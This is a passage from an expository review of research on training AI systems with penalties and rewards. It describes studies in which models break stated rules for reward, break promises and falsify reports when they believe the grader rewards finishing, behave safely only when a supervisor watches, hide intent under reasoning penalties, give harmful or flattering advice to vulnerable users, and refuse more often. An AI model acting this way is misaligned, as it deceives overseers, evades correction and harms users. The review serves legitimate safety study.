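A chatbot that has stopped recommending poison may have lost the ability to do so, or may still have it and not use it. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked inside a small model, GPT-2 medium, to find out which. Each layer of the model contains thousands of units called neurons, and each neuron can add a fixed list of numbers (a vector) to the calculation that produces the next word. They found neurons whose vectors pushed the model towards insults and obscenities. They then trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless sentences, and its average toxicity score on difficult prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

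The toxic vectors hardly changed, and neither did any other part of the network. But many tiny changes together made the network activate the toxic neurons less. Lee and colleagues concluded that the training had bypassed the ability to write toxic text without removing it.

Later work supports the general conclusion but finds that the change isn't limited to a few neurons. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2 medium and three larger models with up to 8 billion parameters. Turning down only the most toxic neurons in each original model, to their level after training, reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of the drop in toxicity. The rest came from small shifts across the whole network. Nearly half of the neurons shifted towards toxicity, and the shifts away from it only slightly outweighed these.

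Completely removing a model's knowledge of harmful things might not be desirable, because a chatbot has to know what poisons a cat in order to warn the owner. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that filtering toxic text out of the pretraining data made a model less likely to write such text, but also worse at recognising it. How widely the penalty suppresses harmful behaviour matters more than whether it removes the knowledge.

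In older chatbots, a penalty mainly changed the start of the answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared the probabilities that safety-trained models and their original versions gave to each word of harmful answers. The probabilities differed a lot for the first few words and much less after that. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its responses to 96.1% of a set of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and that opening accounted for most of its safety. The original model, without safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. Starting its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" lowered the figure to 2.1%, because it had already learned in pretraining how such sentences usually continue.

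Penalties tend to reach only the opening of a response, for the same reason that the Pong agent stopped receiving them. Once a model reliably begins with a refusal, it hardly ever writes the harmful text that would follow, so training has little there to penalise. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) add a mathematical reason in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. After "I apologize, but I cannot", the original model can already predict the rest of a refusal fairly well, and training changes a prediction very little when it is already confident and correct. Their proof assumes the model is nearly certain, but the two models they measured gave the actual next word a probability of around 0.5, so the proof describes a tendency more than a strict limit. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) offers another explanation, that early words receive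 more of the training signal because they influence every later prediction.

Newer methods affect more of the model's response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes training in stages and measures how strongly it suppresses each word of 200 unsafe answers. Between the 20th and 100th positions, average suppression across three models was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO. *SAVeR²* (2026) describes training models to reason about safety before they answer. On safety questions, this changed both the reasoning and the answer throughout, while on general questions the model stayed close to its original version. Shallow suppression therefore seems to result from particular training methods, which developers can change.

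Even where the suppression is shallow, the network's internal state may still reflect that an answer is harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn at various points in an answer and read the internal state there. Harmful and harmless answers became easier to tell apart as the text got longer. The signal was much weaker at the ordinary words of the answer, where the model chooses what to write next. A model can therefore contain a clear sign that its answer is harmful and still continue with it, if training has not connected that sign to the choice of the next word.

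## Does disapproval carry over to situations that were never penalised?

If an owner has objected only to poison and a chatbot then stops recommending snares too, the objection has carried over to a new case. The same-harm test checks for this, and it gets harder as the new case differs more from the one the owner objected to. Another question about keeping cats off a flowerbed differs only a little, while a request to delete a neighbour's photos differs a lot because the words, tools and victim have all changed.

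### Borrowing judgements for a new task

Early attempts brought in moral judgements from outside the task. Wu and Lin (2018), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, proposed taking them from records of ordinary human behaviour. They assumed that most people behave decently whatever they are doing, so records of people jogging or wandering about could teach a robot how to behave on a different task. Their program compares the agent's policy with the human policy in each state. It penalises actions that the agent favours but people almost never take, and gives a bonus for actions that people nearly always take but the agent tends to neglect. The penalty and bonus grow with the overall difference between the two policies in that state.

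In one test, a simulated robot crosses a 10-by-10 room to fetch milk, with 16 babies on the floor, five of them crying. The task reward doesn't mention babies. When the robot also received rewards based on records of "human" choices, it ran into fewer of the quiet babies, comforted more of the crying ones, and learned the task about as fast. But the records came from a program that wandered at random and followed two rules about babies 95% of the time, so the penalties mostly reproduced rules that the researchers had written. The method counted choices separately for each square, so what it learned could apply to a different errand in the same room, but it would offer no guidance in a room where nobody had walked.

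Written language covers many more situations. *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) used a classifier trained on *Goofus & Gallant*, a children's comic strip in which Goofus always misbehaves and Gallant always behaves well. Without further training, the classifier scored descriptions of actions in three small text worlds. In one, a superhero has to stop a bank robbery, and the quickest way is to beat an informant and shoot the robbers. An agent trained on the task reward alone learned to prefer this violent route. When the researchers multiplied the reward by the classifier's score, agents almost always took the longer, peaceful route.

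In another world, a post office clerk loses reward by stopping to help people. Multiplying the reward didn't work there, probably because helping earned no reward to multiply. The agent helped only when the researchers used the classifier to re-rank its options directly, and it then reached about 40% of the best task score. The classifier was also unreliable in situations so unlike the comic strip. On average, it rated "shoot robbers" about as favourably as "capture robbers". Online workers had written three descriptions of each action, and with one set the classifier classified some actions the wrong way round, so the agent behaved well at some points and badly at others.

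*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) tested agents in 25 text adventure games. Annotators read the games' source code and labelled actions such as theft and cruelty to animals by severity. By these labels, 17.2% of the actions that earned points in expert players' walkthroughs were immoral. The researchers used the labels only to evaluate agents, not to penalise them. Instead, a language model trained on everyday moral scenarios steered the agents away from actions it classified as immoral. These agents behaved less immorally than agents without it and made similar progress.

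In the comic-strip and adventure-game experiments, it was the classifier that generalised. A classifier attached to the delivery robot might protect the seedlings on the first day. But such experiments don't show whether penalising an agent for some harmful acts can teach the agent itself to avoid others.

### Penalties for breaking stated rules

Shen tested this in November 2026 with Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model that worked through software tools. The model could complete each task within the rules but could earn more by breaking them. Before training, a program ran an honest solution and a rule-breaking one for each task and confirmed that the rule-breaking one earned more than any honest solution could.

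In one kind of task, the model has a list of computing jobs that it can run locally or send to an outside service. The instructions limit how many requests it may send, but the tools let it send more, which gets more real work done. One copy of the model learned from the task reward alone. Another had 1 subtracted from its reward if it broke any rule. Following the rules is the better choice only if this penalty exceeds the gain from breaking them. A program checked the model's whole history, so the model couldn't escape the penalty by undoing a violation later.

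The table shows the results on new tasks of this kind, with 48 attempts by each version of the model. A violation counts as profitable if it earned more than any honest solution could.

| Result | Before training | Task reward only | Task reward and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any violation | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Profitable violation | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Job finished within the rules | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |

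Training on the task reward alone made the model much more likely to break the rules, even though the instructions stated the rules and the reward measured genuine work. Adding the penalty made the model break them less often than it had before training.

The model could have done this by avoiding the outside service, just as the delivery robot could spare the tulips by avoiding all soil. To check, Shen gave it the same jobs with a larger allowance. In 93.8% of attempts, it used more requests than the smaller allowance permitted and still followed the rules. In one pair of runs, it went from 9 requests to 17 and completed all the available work. The model had evidently learned to adjust its use to the stated limit.

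The effect of the penalty also carried over to limits that were worded or worked differently. On 24 new tasks with various limits and wordings, the penalised model made a profitable violation in only 1 of 288 attempts, compared with 135 for the copy trained without a penalty. When each account had its own limit, a kind of rule that wasn't in the training tasks, the penalised model made 3 profitable violations in 96 attempts and the copy made 75.

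In a harder test, the rules changed during the work. The model had to carry out some computations and publish a piece of software with a valid test report. After the software passed, the owner changed the testing rule, so the old report no longer counted. A later review also changed the conditions for approval. Training had covered only tasks about resource limits. On 32 of these new tasks, with two attempts at each, all three versions of the model completed all the work, but the copy trained with the penalty finished within the rules 89.1% of the time, compared with 53.1% for the copy trained without it and 67.2% for the original model.

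This is good evidence that a penalty can affect behaviour even under rules whose violation was never penalised. But in this test, the copy trained without a penalty broke a rule in 30 of its 64 attempts, and only 6 of those 30 earned more than an honest solution could. The penalty may therefore have done more to teach the model to check which rules currently applied than to teach it to resist temptation.

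The benefit was smaller when more things changed at once. In one set of tasks, the owner also withdrew permission to use an outside company and later restored it with new limits on the data. The model finished within the rules in 56.3% of attempts after training with the penalty, 45.3% after training without it, and 42.2% before training.

Shen also tested the model on a very different kind of task from the one used in training. In training, the model repaired software and could cheat by altering the checks or publishing an outdated report. In the test, it allocated resources over several periods and could cheat by using more than it was allowed. Profitable violations occurred in 27.4% of attempts after training with a penalty for cheating, 45.2% after training without it, and 32.3% for the original model. Counting all violations, the model trained with the penalty broke rules in 39 of 62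 attempts, the same number as the original model. The penalty mostly prevented training from making the model worse at respecting resource limits, but did little to make it better.

Penalties were also less effective against habits the model had already learned. Shen took a copy that often exceeded its allowance and continued its training with the penalty. The copy still broke a rule in 34 of 48 attempts at the API task, compared with 44 without the penalty.

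Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, penalised particular actions instead of whole attempts. Their model, also with 4 billion parameters, typed commands into a working computer system, and a program penalised destructive ones such as deleting a database. The penalty reduced violations from 3.71 to 0.66 per attempt. The model rarely completed the tasks with or without it, so the result is weak evidence about more capable agents. In a separate test, a penalty with no reward for finishing the task made the model stop acting, and its success rate fell to zero in every run. Li and Shi therefore recommend also rewarding the permitted alternative to each forbidden act and starting with a few demonstrations. They tested the model on new cases of the rules it had been penalised for breaking, but not on new rules.

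Shen tested penalties under unusually favourable conditions. An automatic checker supplied the penalty, whereas a human overseer would miss some violations. The instructions stated the rules, so the model never had to work out that an act was harmful. Stopping at nine requests because the instructions allow nine is easier than recognising, without a rule about snares, that a snare would injure a cat. The main experiments also used one small model, and most of the rules concerned allowances and approvals, so the results may not extend to much more capable models or to injuries.

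The experiments also do not show what happens when breaking a rule brings a far larger reward than it did in training. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) proposes testing this by keeping the rule fixed, raising the value of completing the task beyond the training range, and measuring how often a language model breaks the rule. This test, which is still only a proposal, would be close to the counterweight test.

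### Rewarding good conduct as well

OpenAI has reported a much broader effect from training that used approval as well as disapproval. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) chose 15 traits, such as honesty, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. A language model wrote difficult conversations that called for these traits in 12 fields, including medicine, law and engineering. Each conversation came with criteria for what a good answer should do and which failures it should avoid.

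The researchers replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with these conversations and compared the result with a model given the same amount of ordinary training. The model trained on the traits did better on 44 of 53 outside evaluations, which covered deception, reward hacking, safety, health and other subjects, and its scores rose by an average of 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the 53 changes were statistically significant improvements, and three were significant declines.

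To see how far the effect could travel, the researchers trained another model whose special conversations were all about health. It improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. On a test of cheating in impossible programming tasks, where a higher score means less cheating, it scored 0.400, compared with 0.136 for the ordinary model. The model trained on all the fields also improved on a test of deceptive tool use, although the special conversations didn't train good conduct with tools. (Other safety training in chat has failed to reach tool use.)

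These gains depended on which answers the training rewarded, not only on the conversations it used. The researchers trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for ordinary helpfulness and following instructions. That model didn't improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while the model rewarded for the traits improved significantly on seven.

But the experiment combines disapproval with reward, so it doesn't isolate the effect of disapproval. Suppose a patient asks how to stop taking a sedative. An answer could score well for suggesting a gradual reduction under a doctor's care, or badly for recommending an abrupt stop. If the model's advice improves, both the high and low scores may have contributed. Researchers could separate the two effects by training one model only on the failures to avoid and another only on the conduct to encourage, but the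 study doesn't include this comparison.

Some of the change was extra caution. The model trained on the traits refused 23.9% of requests on the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the ordinary model. In everyday conversations, refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. But refusals don't account for most of the improvement. In cases where neither model refused, the model trained on the traits still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

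It is less clear how new the test situations were. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a test for cheating in code and a test for deceptive reasoning may both depend on a general tendency to be honest, which their training rewarded. This fits their hypothesis that many kinds of good conduct depend on a few broad traits, so strengthening those traits in one field should improve conduct in others. They found some support for this in the scores of existing OpenAI models. A single factor accounted for 28.2% of the variation across alignment evaluations, where chance would produce about 15% to 21%. But the average correlation between two evaluations was only about 0.11, so a model's score on one test only weakly predicted its score on another.

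The improvement also partly persisted under instructions to behave badly. When a prompt steered the models towards inaccurate and unsafe medical advice, the average score on health evaluations fell by 0.251 for the ordinary model and by 0.119 for the model trained on the traits.

### When later training rewards harm

A model's safety training may also have to withstand later training that rewards harm. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) studied this in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, using 11 chat models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Another language model played the users and rated the answers. Half of the simulated users preferred answers that encouraged a harmful plan or agreed with their political views. For example, an aspiring fashion model asked whether to start smoking to stay thin, and one chatbot learned to answer "Go for it!" The researchers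 measured how much more harmful or flattering the answers became for these users than for the others.

In a setting called Therapy Talk, the chatbot acted as a therapist, and its instructions identified which users were vulnerable. After training, larger models were less harmful than smaller ones. To find out why, the researchers gave the same training to two models with about 7 billion parameters that had not been through safety training. These became about as harmful as the smallest chat models, which suggests that safety training had kept the larger ones from becoming as harmful. The evidence is limited because the comparison involved only two models in one setting, and those models also lacked the chat models' training in following instructions.

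Eshuijs and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. In the kind of reinforcement learning they used, a model learns only from its own answers. If safety training has made the model extremely unlikely to encourage smoking, the later rewards have little chance to reinforce that behaviour.

The effect of size reversed in the other two settings, where larger models became more harmful or more flattering than smaller ones. In one, the chatbot was a general assistant, and only a user's writing style hinted that they wanted encouragement. In the other, users wanted the chatbot to agree with their politics. The researchers then made the general assistant a therapist, described the vulnerable users explicitly and removed the differences in writing style. With all three changes, the pattern came close to the one in Therapy Talk. Larger models seem to respond better to clear warnings but also to be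 better at exploiting subtle hints about what a user wants to hear.

This shows that good behaviour in one setting is a poor guide to behaviour in another. It doesn't show that safety training itself made models more harmful in those two settings, because the researchers didn't compare models with and without it there. Even within one setting, good behaviour at the start of training could be a poor guide to later behaviour. In Therapy Talk, a model with 4 billion parameters initially treated vulnerable users no worse than others, but during training it became more harmful to them than two smaller models from the same family did.

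### When the agent cannot see what is permitted

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that training can't make an agent's actions safe if the agent lacks the information that determines whether those actions are permitted. A command to delete a customer's account looks the same whether or not the user has authorised the deletion, and whether the instruction came from the user or from an attacker who hid it in a document. If the model's input doesn't include these facts, its decision can't depend on them. Li and Zhao contrast actions with harmful text, which they consider equally harmful whoever asks for it. The warning about antifreeze showed that this view of text is too simple, but their point about actions doesn't depend on it.

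A small calculation shows the limit. Suppose the delivery robot receives the message "cut across the bed today" without the sender's name. The owner sends 80% of such messages, and a neighbour's child sends the rest. If the robot obeys with probability q, it makes the wrong choice with probability

0.2q + 0.8(1 − q)

This is 20% if the robot always obeys and 80% if it never does, and no value of q brings it below 20%. A large penalty for unauthorised crossings might make the robot ignore every message, but it can't help the robot distinguish the owner's messages from the child's.

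Li and Zhao argue that training in such cases teaches an agent to react to superficial features. They cite a model trained to resist malicious instructions. It carried out an account deletion in 78% of attacks that presented the deletion as a software test, because the requests lacked the words it had learned to associate with danger. The original model refused. Models with this kind of training also failed at the first step of 47% to 77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the original model. Li and Zhao conclude that a separate program should record what the user has authorised and check every action before it takes effect.

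Shen's results count against part of this argument. The instructions stated what the model was allowed to do, and the penalty taught it to use that information. With the same jobs and tools, it sent more requests when it had permission and fewer when it didn't. The argument against training therefore applies only when information about authority is missing, and developers can often supply it. An agent may also be able to ask for it. The calculation includes only two choices for the robot, but if the robot can check with the owner before crossing the bed, a penalty could teach it to do so.

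The answer is incomplete because Shen's tasks used only genuine permissions, so they didn't test whether the model could recognise a false one planted by an attacker. Even with true information, the model trained with the penalty broke a rule in 8.3% of attempts at the API task and 10.9% at the tasks with changing test rules.

The separate program that Li and Zhao recommend also has a practical advantage. If a program can reliably detect a violation in order to penalise it, a similar program can often block the action beforehand, as the software fence around the flowerbed does. What the agent has learned matters more when no program can recognise the harm. The penalties then have to come from people or other models, which sometimes miss harm and sometimes penalise harmless acts.

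## Does the agent behave well only when it expects to be judged?

If the people or programs that give out penalties can't see everything, an agent may score best by behaving well only when they are watching. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a simple world in which this happens. The agent crosses a grid to reach a goal, either by a short route over a yellow square or by a longer route around it. It gets 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point for every step. It loses another 30 for stepping on the yellow square, but only if a supervisor is present. Each round starts with a 50% chance that a supervisor is present, and the agent can see whether one is. A second score, which the agent never sees, subtracts the 30 points with or without a supervisor, because the designers want the agent to always stay off the square.

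Leike and colleagues trained two standard RL programs in this world for a million steps each. Both learned to take the short route when the supervisor was away. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) uses a version in which the short route takes three steps and the long one nine. The table compares the returns of three policies in that version to show why the programs learned this behavior.

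| Policy | Return when watched | Return when unwatched | Average return | Average hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the short route | 17 | 47 | 32 | 17 |
| Always take the long route | 41 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Take the long route only when watched | 41 | 47 | 44 | 29 |

The third policy has the highest return, so an agent that learns that policy has not misjudged its reward. A larger penalty wouldn't help, because the probability of detection is zero whenever the supervisor is away.

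If the agent couldn't tell whether anyone was watching, it would do better to take the long route every time, for an average of 41, than the shorter route, for an average of 32. Leike and colleagues therefore suggest random inspections. With these returns, inspecting slightly more than one round in five would be enough, provided the agent couldn't recognise an inspection. Some machines can, and Leike and colleagues give the example of diesel cars that behaved differently when they detected an emissions test. They also suggest penalising the agent in proportion to how much its actions reveal about whether the supervisor is present.

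Another remedy is to give the agent no training signal for unwatched actions, instead of counting them as actions without a penalty. *Parenting* (2019) describes an agent that learned this way from a supervisor's feedback. It trained with the supervisor present, using 50 requests for feedback. When the researchers removed the supervisor, the agent still took the right route in 96 of 100 trials, and in the other four it ran into a wall. It had never learned that the short route brought more reward when nobody was watching, so it kept taking the route it had been taught. That protection would probably weaken if the agent kept learning from a task reward while unwatched.

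Language models have the same difficulty in this world. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) first tested four models without telling them the goal, the rewards or the safety rule. All four preferred the short route whether or not the supervisor was there, mostly because they didn't know about the penalty. They then trained smaller models on the visible reward. The largest of these, with 14 billion parameters, reached a return of about 40 but a hidden score of only about 25. An agent that took the short route in every unwatched round would have the same gap of 15, since half the rounds are unwatched and each crossing takes 30 points off the hidden score.

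Çağatan and Zhao attribute the problem to poor exploration, because the models settled on the short route before they discovered the safe one. That may explain why some of them crossed the square while the supervisor was present, but it can't be the whole explanation. An agent that had found both routes would still get a higher return from the short one when the supervisor was absent.

Gallego gave two language models a warning after each dangerous step, including when the supervisor was away, and had them write rules for themselves between rounds. Gemini 3 Flash took the long route in the final round of every run, but it often did so without the warnings too. The results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 are unclear, because Gallego reports a hidden score of 41 in the text but a median of 25 in the detailed results. Since the warnings continued while the supervisor was away, the experiment doesn't test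 what a model does when nobody can detect the harm.

### Whose preferences does the model follow?

A deployed language model usually sees no sign of whether a supervisor is present, but it may have beliefs about what its grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested how much such beliefs affect a model's behaviour. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety group Apollo Research, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to detect in ordinary use because, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the grader behaves exactly like one that follows the developers.

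The researchers therefore gave models false beliefs in which the grader and the company's leaders wanted different things. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and manuals describing a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and leaders who insist on honesty. They trained a second copy on documents that swapped these preferences. The documents never showed a model acting on either preference, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

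The models were versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a single capabilities-focused RL run with no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then couldn't finish a coding task without that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
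|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In the early version, believing that the grader rewards finishing roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise, compared with the opposite belief. In the late version, the same belief multiplied the odds by about 68. The same pattern appeared in a test where the model could finish its task only by falsifying reports.

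Højmark and colleagues also used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. They set the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders and an invented European law, and compared four stages of training on 14 tests. On average, the grader's influence grew during training, while results changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so a better ability to absorb any document can't alone explain the growth. The growth was uneven, though, and the evidence for it was mixed on two of the four main tests.

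The method also picked out models that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tasks. For gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 33 percentage points before that training and 86 afterwards. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the shift rose from 2 to 15 points.

These results don't show how o3 or any other model behaves after safety training. Safety training might teach a model to keep promises even when the grader doesn't reward it for doing so. Or it might teach the model only that graders reward kept promises. Both lessons would earn the same reward in training. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the second will become more common as models become more reward-seeking, but they didn't test this on the o3 versions. They also used mostly short tasks, and training on the documents may have changed more than the models' beliefs.

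The effect may not be general either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, a model whose developers have published versions from before and after RL, and didn't find the effect. This may be because RL didn't make Olmo reward-seeking, or because the documents didn't change its beliefs enough. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their own documents many times to get reliable results, and they warn that a negative result on a new model is hard to interpret.

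### Reward-seeking or a reasonable reading?

A model can have innocent reasons for following a grader's preference. If it learns that the grader rewards a certain coding style, it may infer that users like that style too and adopt it to please them. Højmark and colleagues saw this kind of inference in early experiments. One model, which they had trained to please OpenAI's leaders, learned that a European law favoured a style and concluded that the leaders must favour it too. The final documents therefore always put the two sides in conflict.

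Even then, a model might treat the grader as better evidence of what the developers want than their own statements. An owner who talks about tulips but pays only for fast deliveries gives the robot some reason to think speed matters more. This excuse is weaker in the promise test because, according to the documents, leaders regarded any lie as a failure, whether or not the agent finished the task. In one published example, a late version of o3 recalled that standard, reasoned that its answers were usually graded on passing tests, and broke the promise. The researchers hand-picked this example, so it shows that this reasoning occurs but not how often.

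It is also possible to make the opposite mistake and read reward-seeking as loyalty to the user. Some models recognised the conflict as a test and sided with the user because they expected the graders to reward that. A model's stated reasoning can reveal this motive, but doesn't always. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. This awareness doesn't prove that the model acts on it. Developers also can't safely train the stated reasoning to look better, because penalising it can lead a model to hide its intent, as Baker and colleagues found in 2025.

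Evidence of good conduct on realistic material includes OpenAI's study of beneficial traits. But graders scored the answers in that study, so a reward-seeking model could also have improved by guessing their standards. Cases are most informative when the model has good reason to think its grader and its developers want different things, but such cases are rare in ordinary use.

### Misbehaviour that returns in familiar settings

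An agent can also learn to misbehave only in particular settings, without any belief about a grader. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that had learned to cheat in real coding environments from the company's training also engaged in other misconduct, including sabotage and cooperation with malicious users. After ordinary RLHF on chat prompts, the models behaved well in chat but continued to misbehave in agent tasks. According to the summary of these results in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, more varied safety training worked, as did preventing the cheating in the first place.

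But the work that gives that summary found models that learned to cheat without becoming severely misaligned. Those models learned through RL alone, while Anthropic's experiment also used invented documents, which may account for part of the difference.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) showed how standard tests can miss the problem. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless. The trained model gave no harmful or malicious answers to a standard set of general questions. It responded normally to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

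A second experiment mixed code containing security flaws with ordinary helpful chat. Even when 90% of the examples were flawed code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. When a prompt asked for the answer in a format that resembled code, the rate of misaligned answers rose to 25%, and it was still 22% when only 20% of the examples were flawed code. A model trained first on the flawed code and then on 10,000 examples of good chat could pass the standard tests and still misbehave when the prompt resembled a coding task.

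These models learned by copying examples, so the experiments don't test penalties directly. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, used RL. They first taught gpt-oss-20b, a smaller open OpenAI model, a set of rules that included not helping anyone cause serious harm. They then rewarded harmful answers to requests in one format and penalised harmful answers to the same requests in plain form. The format therefore indicated whether harm would be penalised, as the supervisor's presence or absence did in the earlier example.

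For comparison, they ran the same RL on a copy that hadn't learned the rules. Its rate of harmful answers in the rewarded format rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps, but it still refused nearly all the plain requests. The models that had learned the rules changed more slowly and had reached 60% by then. After 120 steps, though, they gave harmful answers about as often as the copy, so a penalty in one setting did little to stop behavior that training rewarded in another.

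### Permission to take the shortcut

Developers can't always find every loophole in a training task, so some tell the model during training that it may use loopholes, a method called inoculation prompting. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that models given such a prompt still learned to cheat, but the prompt largely stopped the cheating from spreading to other misconduct.

This seems to work because the prompt leaves training with less to change. Suppose a model cheats on 10% of coding tasks, and the reward would raise this to 90%. Without the prompt, training has to make the model much more inclined to cheat. If the prompt alone gets it to cheat 85% of the time, training has to add only 5 points, and the model may behave well again when developers remove the prompt. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) sketches this explanation mathematically and reports that prompts that cause more bad behaviour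 before training tend to leave less of it afterwards.

However, the behaviour doesn't disappear. In a second paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), researchers trained models on flawed code under a prompt that called the assistant malicious. The models rarely misbehaved without a prompt, but readily did when told they were evil. They also misbehaved under prompts about writing code, including one that said the model writes secure code. Using three sets of training data, Dubiński and colleagues also found that prompts resembling the training prompt could bring the misconduct back, even if they meant the opposite. The effect was smaller but still present when models trained on their own answers or on examples that included reasoning, which is closer to how developers use the method.

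If the owner tells the delivery robot "you may cross the bed today" before each training trip, the robot has less reason to learn that it should cross whenever crossing is advantageous. But it may still learn that any instruction mentioning the bed is permission to cross.

### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Developers usually try to prevent narrow habits by training on more kinds of task, but *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that this makes reward-seeking more likely. Suppose that reward-seeking, the strategy of working out what the grader wants, starts out 1,000 times rarer than the ordinary habit for each kind of task. Both work equally well, and every success makes a strategy 10% more common. After 100 successes on one kind of task, both have grown by the same factor, so the habit is still 1,000 times more common. If the 100 successes are spread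 evenly across ten kinds of task, each habit has grown by 10% only ten times, while reward-seeking has grown by 10% 100 times. Reward-seeking is then about five times as common as any single habit.

In the *Physics of RL* model, enough variety in the training tasks can lead to reward-seeking even if it starts out very unlikely. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a more formal way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. It likewise predicts that, for a fixed amount of training, variety favours strategies that work across many tasks, including reward-seeking.

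But the argument applies to any strategy that works everywhere, including doing what the developers intend. Reward-seeking has an advantage over that strategy only on tasks where the grader rewards something the developers didn't want. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that score about as well as possible in training, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. Permission to use loopholes may also help, because a model that aims to do as its developers ask can then take the rewarded shortcut without giving up that aim.

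## Do reasons teach more than penalties?

When a delivery robot drives onto a flowerbed, its owner can shout "no" or say "you're crushing the tulips". The "no" doesn't show whether the problem was the bed, the soil, the damaged plants or the owner's presence. The second response identifies the damaged plants as the problem, if the robot can connect the words with what its camera shows.

*Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020) recorded how people teach when they can type whatever they like. In each of 104 pairs, a learner had eight seconds per round to steer a robot around a screen, collecting coloured shapes without knowing their values. A teacher who could see the values sent messages after each of ten rounds. In 63% of rounds the teacher judged what the learner had done ("Not a good move"). In 34% the teacher described what was good or bad ("I think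 Yellow is bad"), and in 6% the teacher said what the learner should have done. Teachers tended to start with descriptions and turn to plain praise and criticism as the learner improved. Descriptions became more common again when scores dropped in the sixth round.

The researchers then built programs that learn from such messages. Their main method assumes that

ζ ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

where ζ is how positive or negative the message sounds, each w is how much the teacher likes one feature, and each f is the share of the message that concerns that feature. A "bad" worth −10 after the trip over the tulips concerns all four features equally, so each f is ¼. With the researchers' settings, the robot's estimate for every one of the four falls from 0 to about −9.3, and it would avoid bare soil as much as plants. "Crushing plants is bad" has an f of 1 for plants and 0 for everything else, so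 only the estimate for plants falls, to about −9.8.

The best program reached 58.2% of the highest possible score when it learned only from descriptions and 50.4% when it learned only from judgements. But its score from descriptions fell to 40.6% without built-in assumptions about how people talk, such as that a feature mentioned in a neutral tone is a good one. These assumptions suit a game about collecting shapes better than a garden, where the program could take an owner's gasp of "the tulips!" as a recommendation. A neural network trained on the same kind of messages mishandled negative descriptions, which teachers rarely wrote, so objections that gave a reason were among the messages it interpreted worst.

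A person can also attach a reason to a penalty. In ITERS, a method by Gajcin and colleagues, a user who marks a stretch of bad behaviour can say which feature, action or simple rule made it bad. The program then generates 10,000 variations that keep what the user named and randomise the rest, and a network learns to penalise them all. If the tulip owner named the crushed plants, the variations would include crushed plants on a patio with nobody watching.

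In three simulated tasks, agents corrected in this way learned to behave about as well as agents trained on the right reward. They needed an average of 3 marked stretches in a small grid world, about 4 in a stock-ordering task and 123 in motorway driving. However, a program played the user and always gave the right explanation, and the researchers reported no run without explanations, so it is unclear how much effort the explanations saved. An owner who clicked on "soil" by mistake would presumably give the robot 10,000 examples of the wrong lesson.

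### Teaching Claude why

These programs can use a reason only if it fits a list of features or rules, but a language model can learn from one written in ordinary prose. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used such reasons to train its Claude models.

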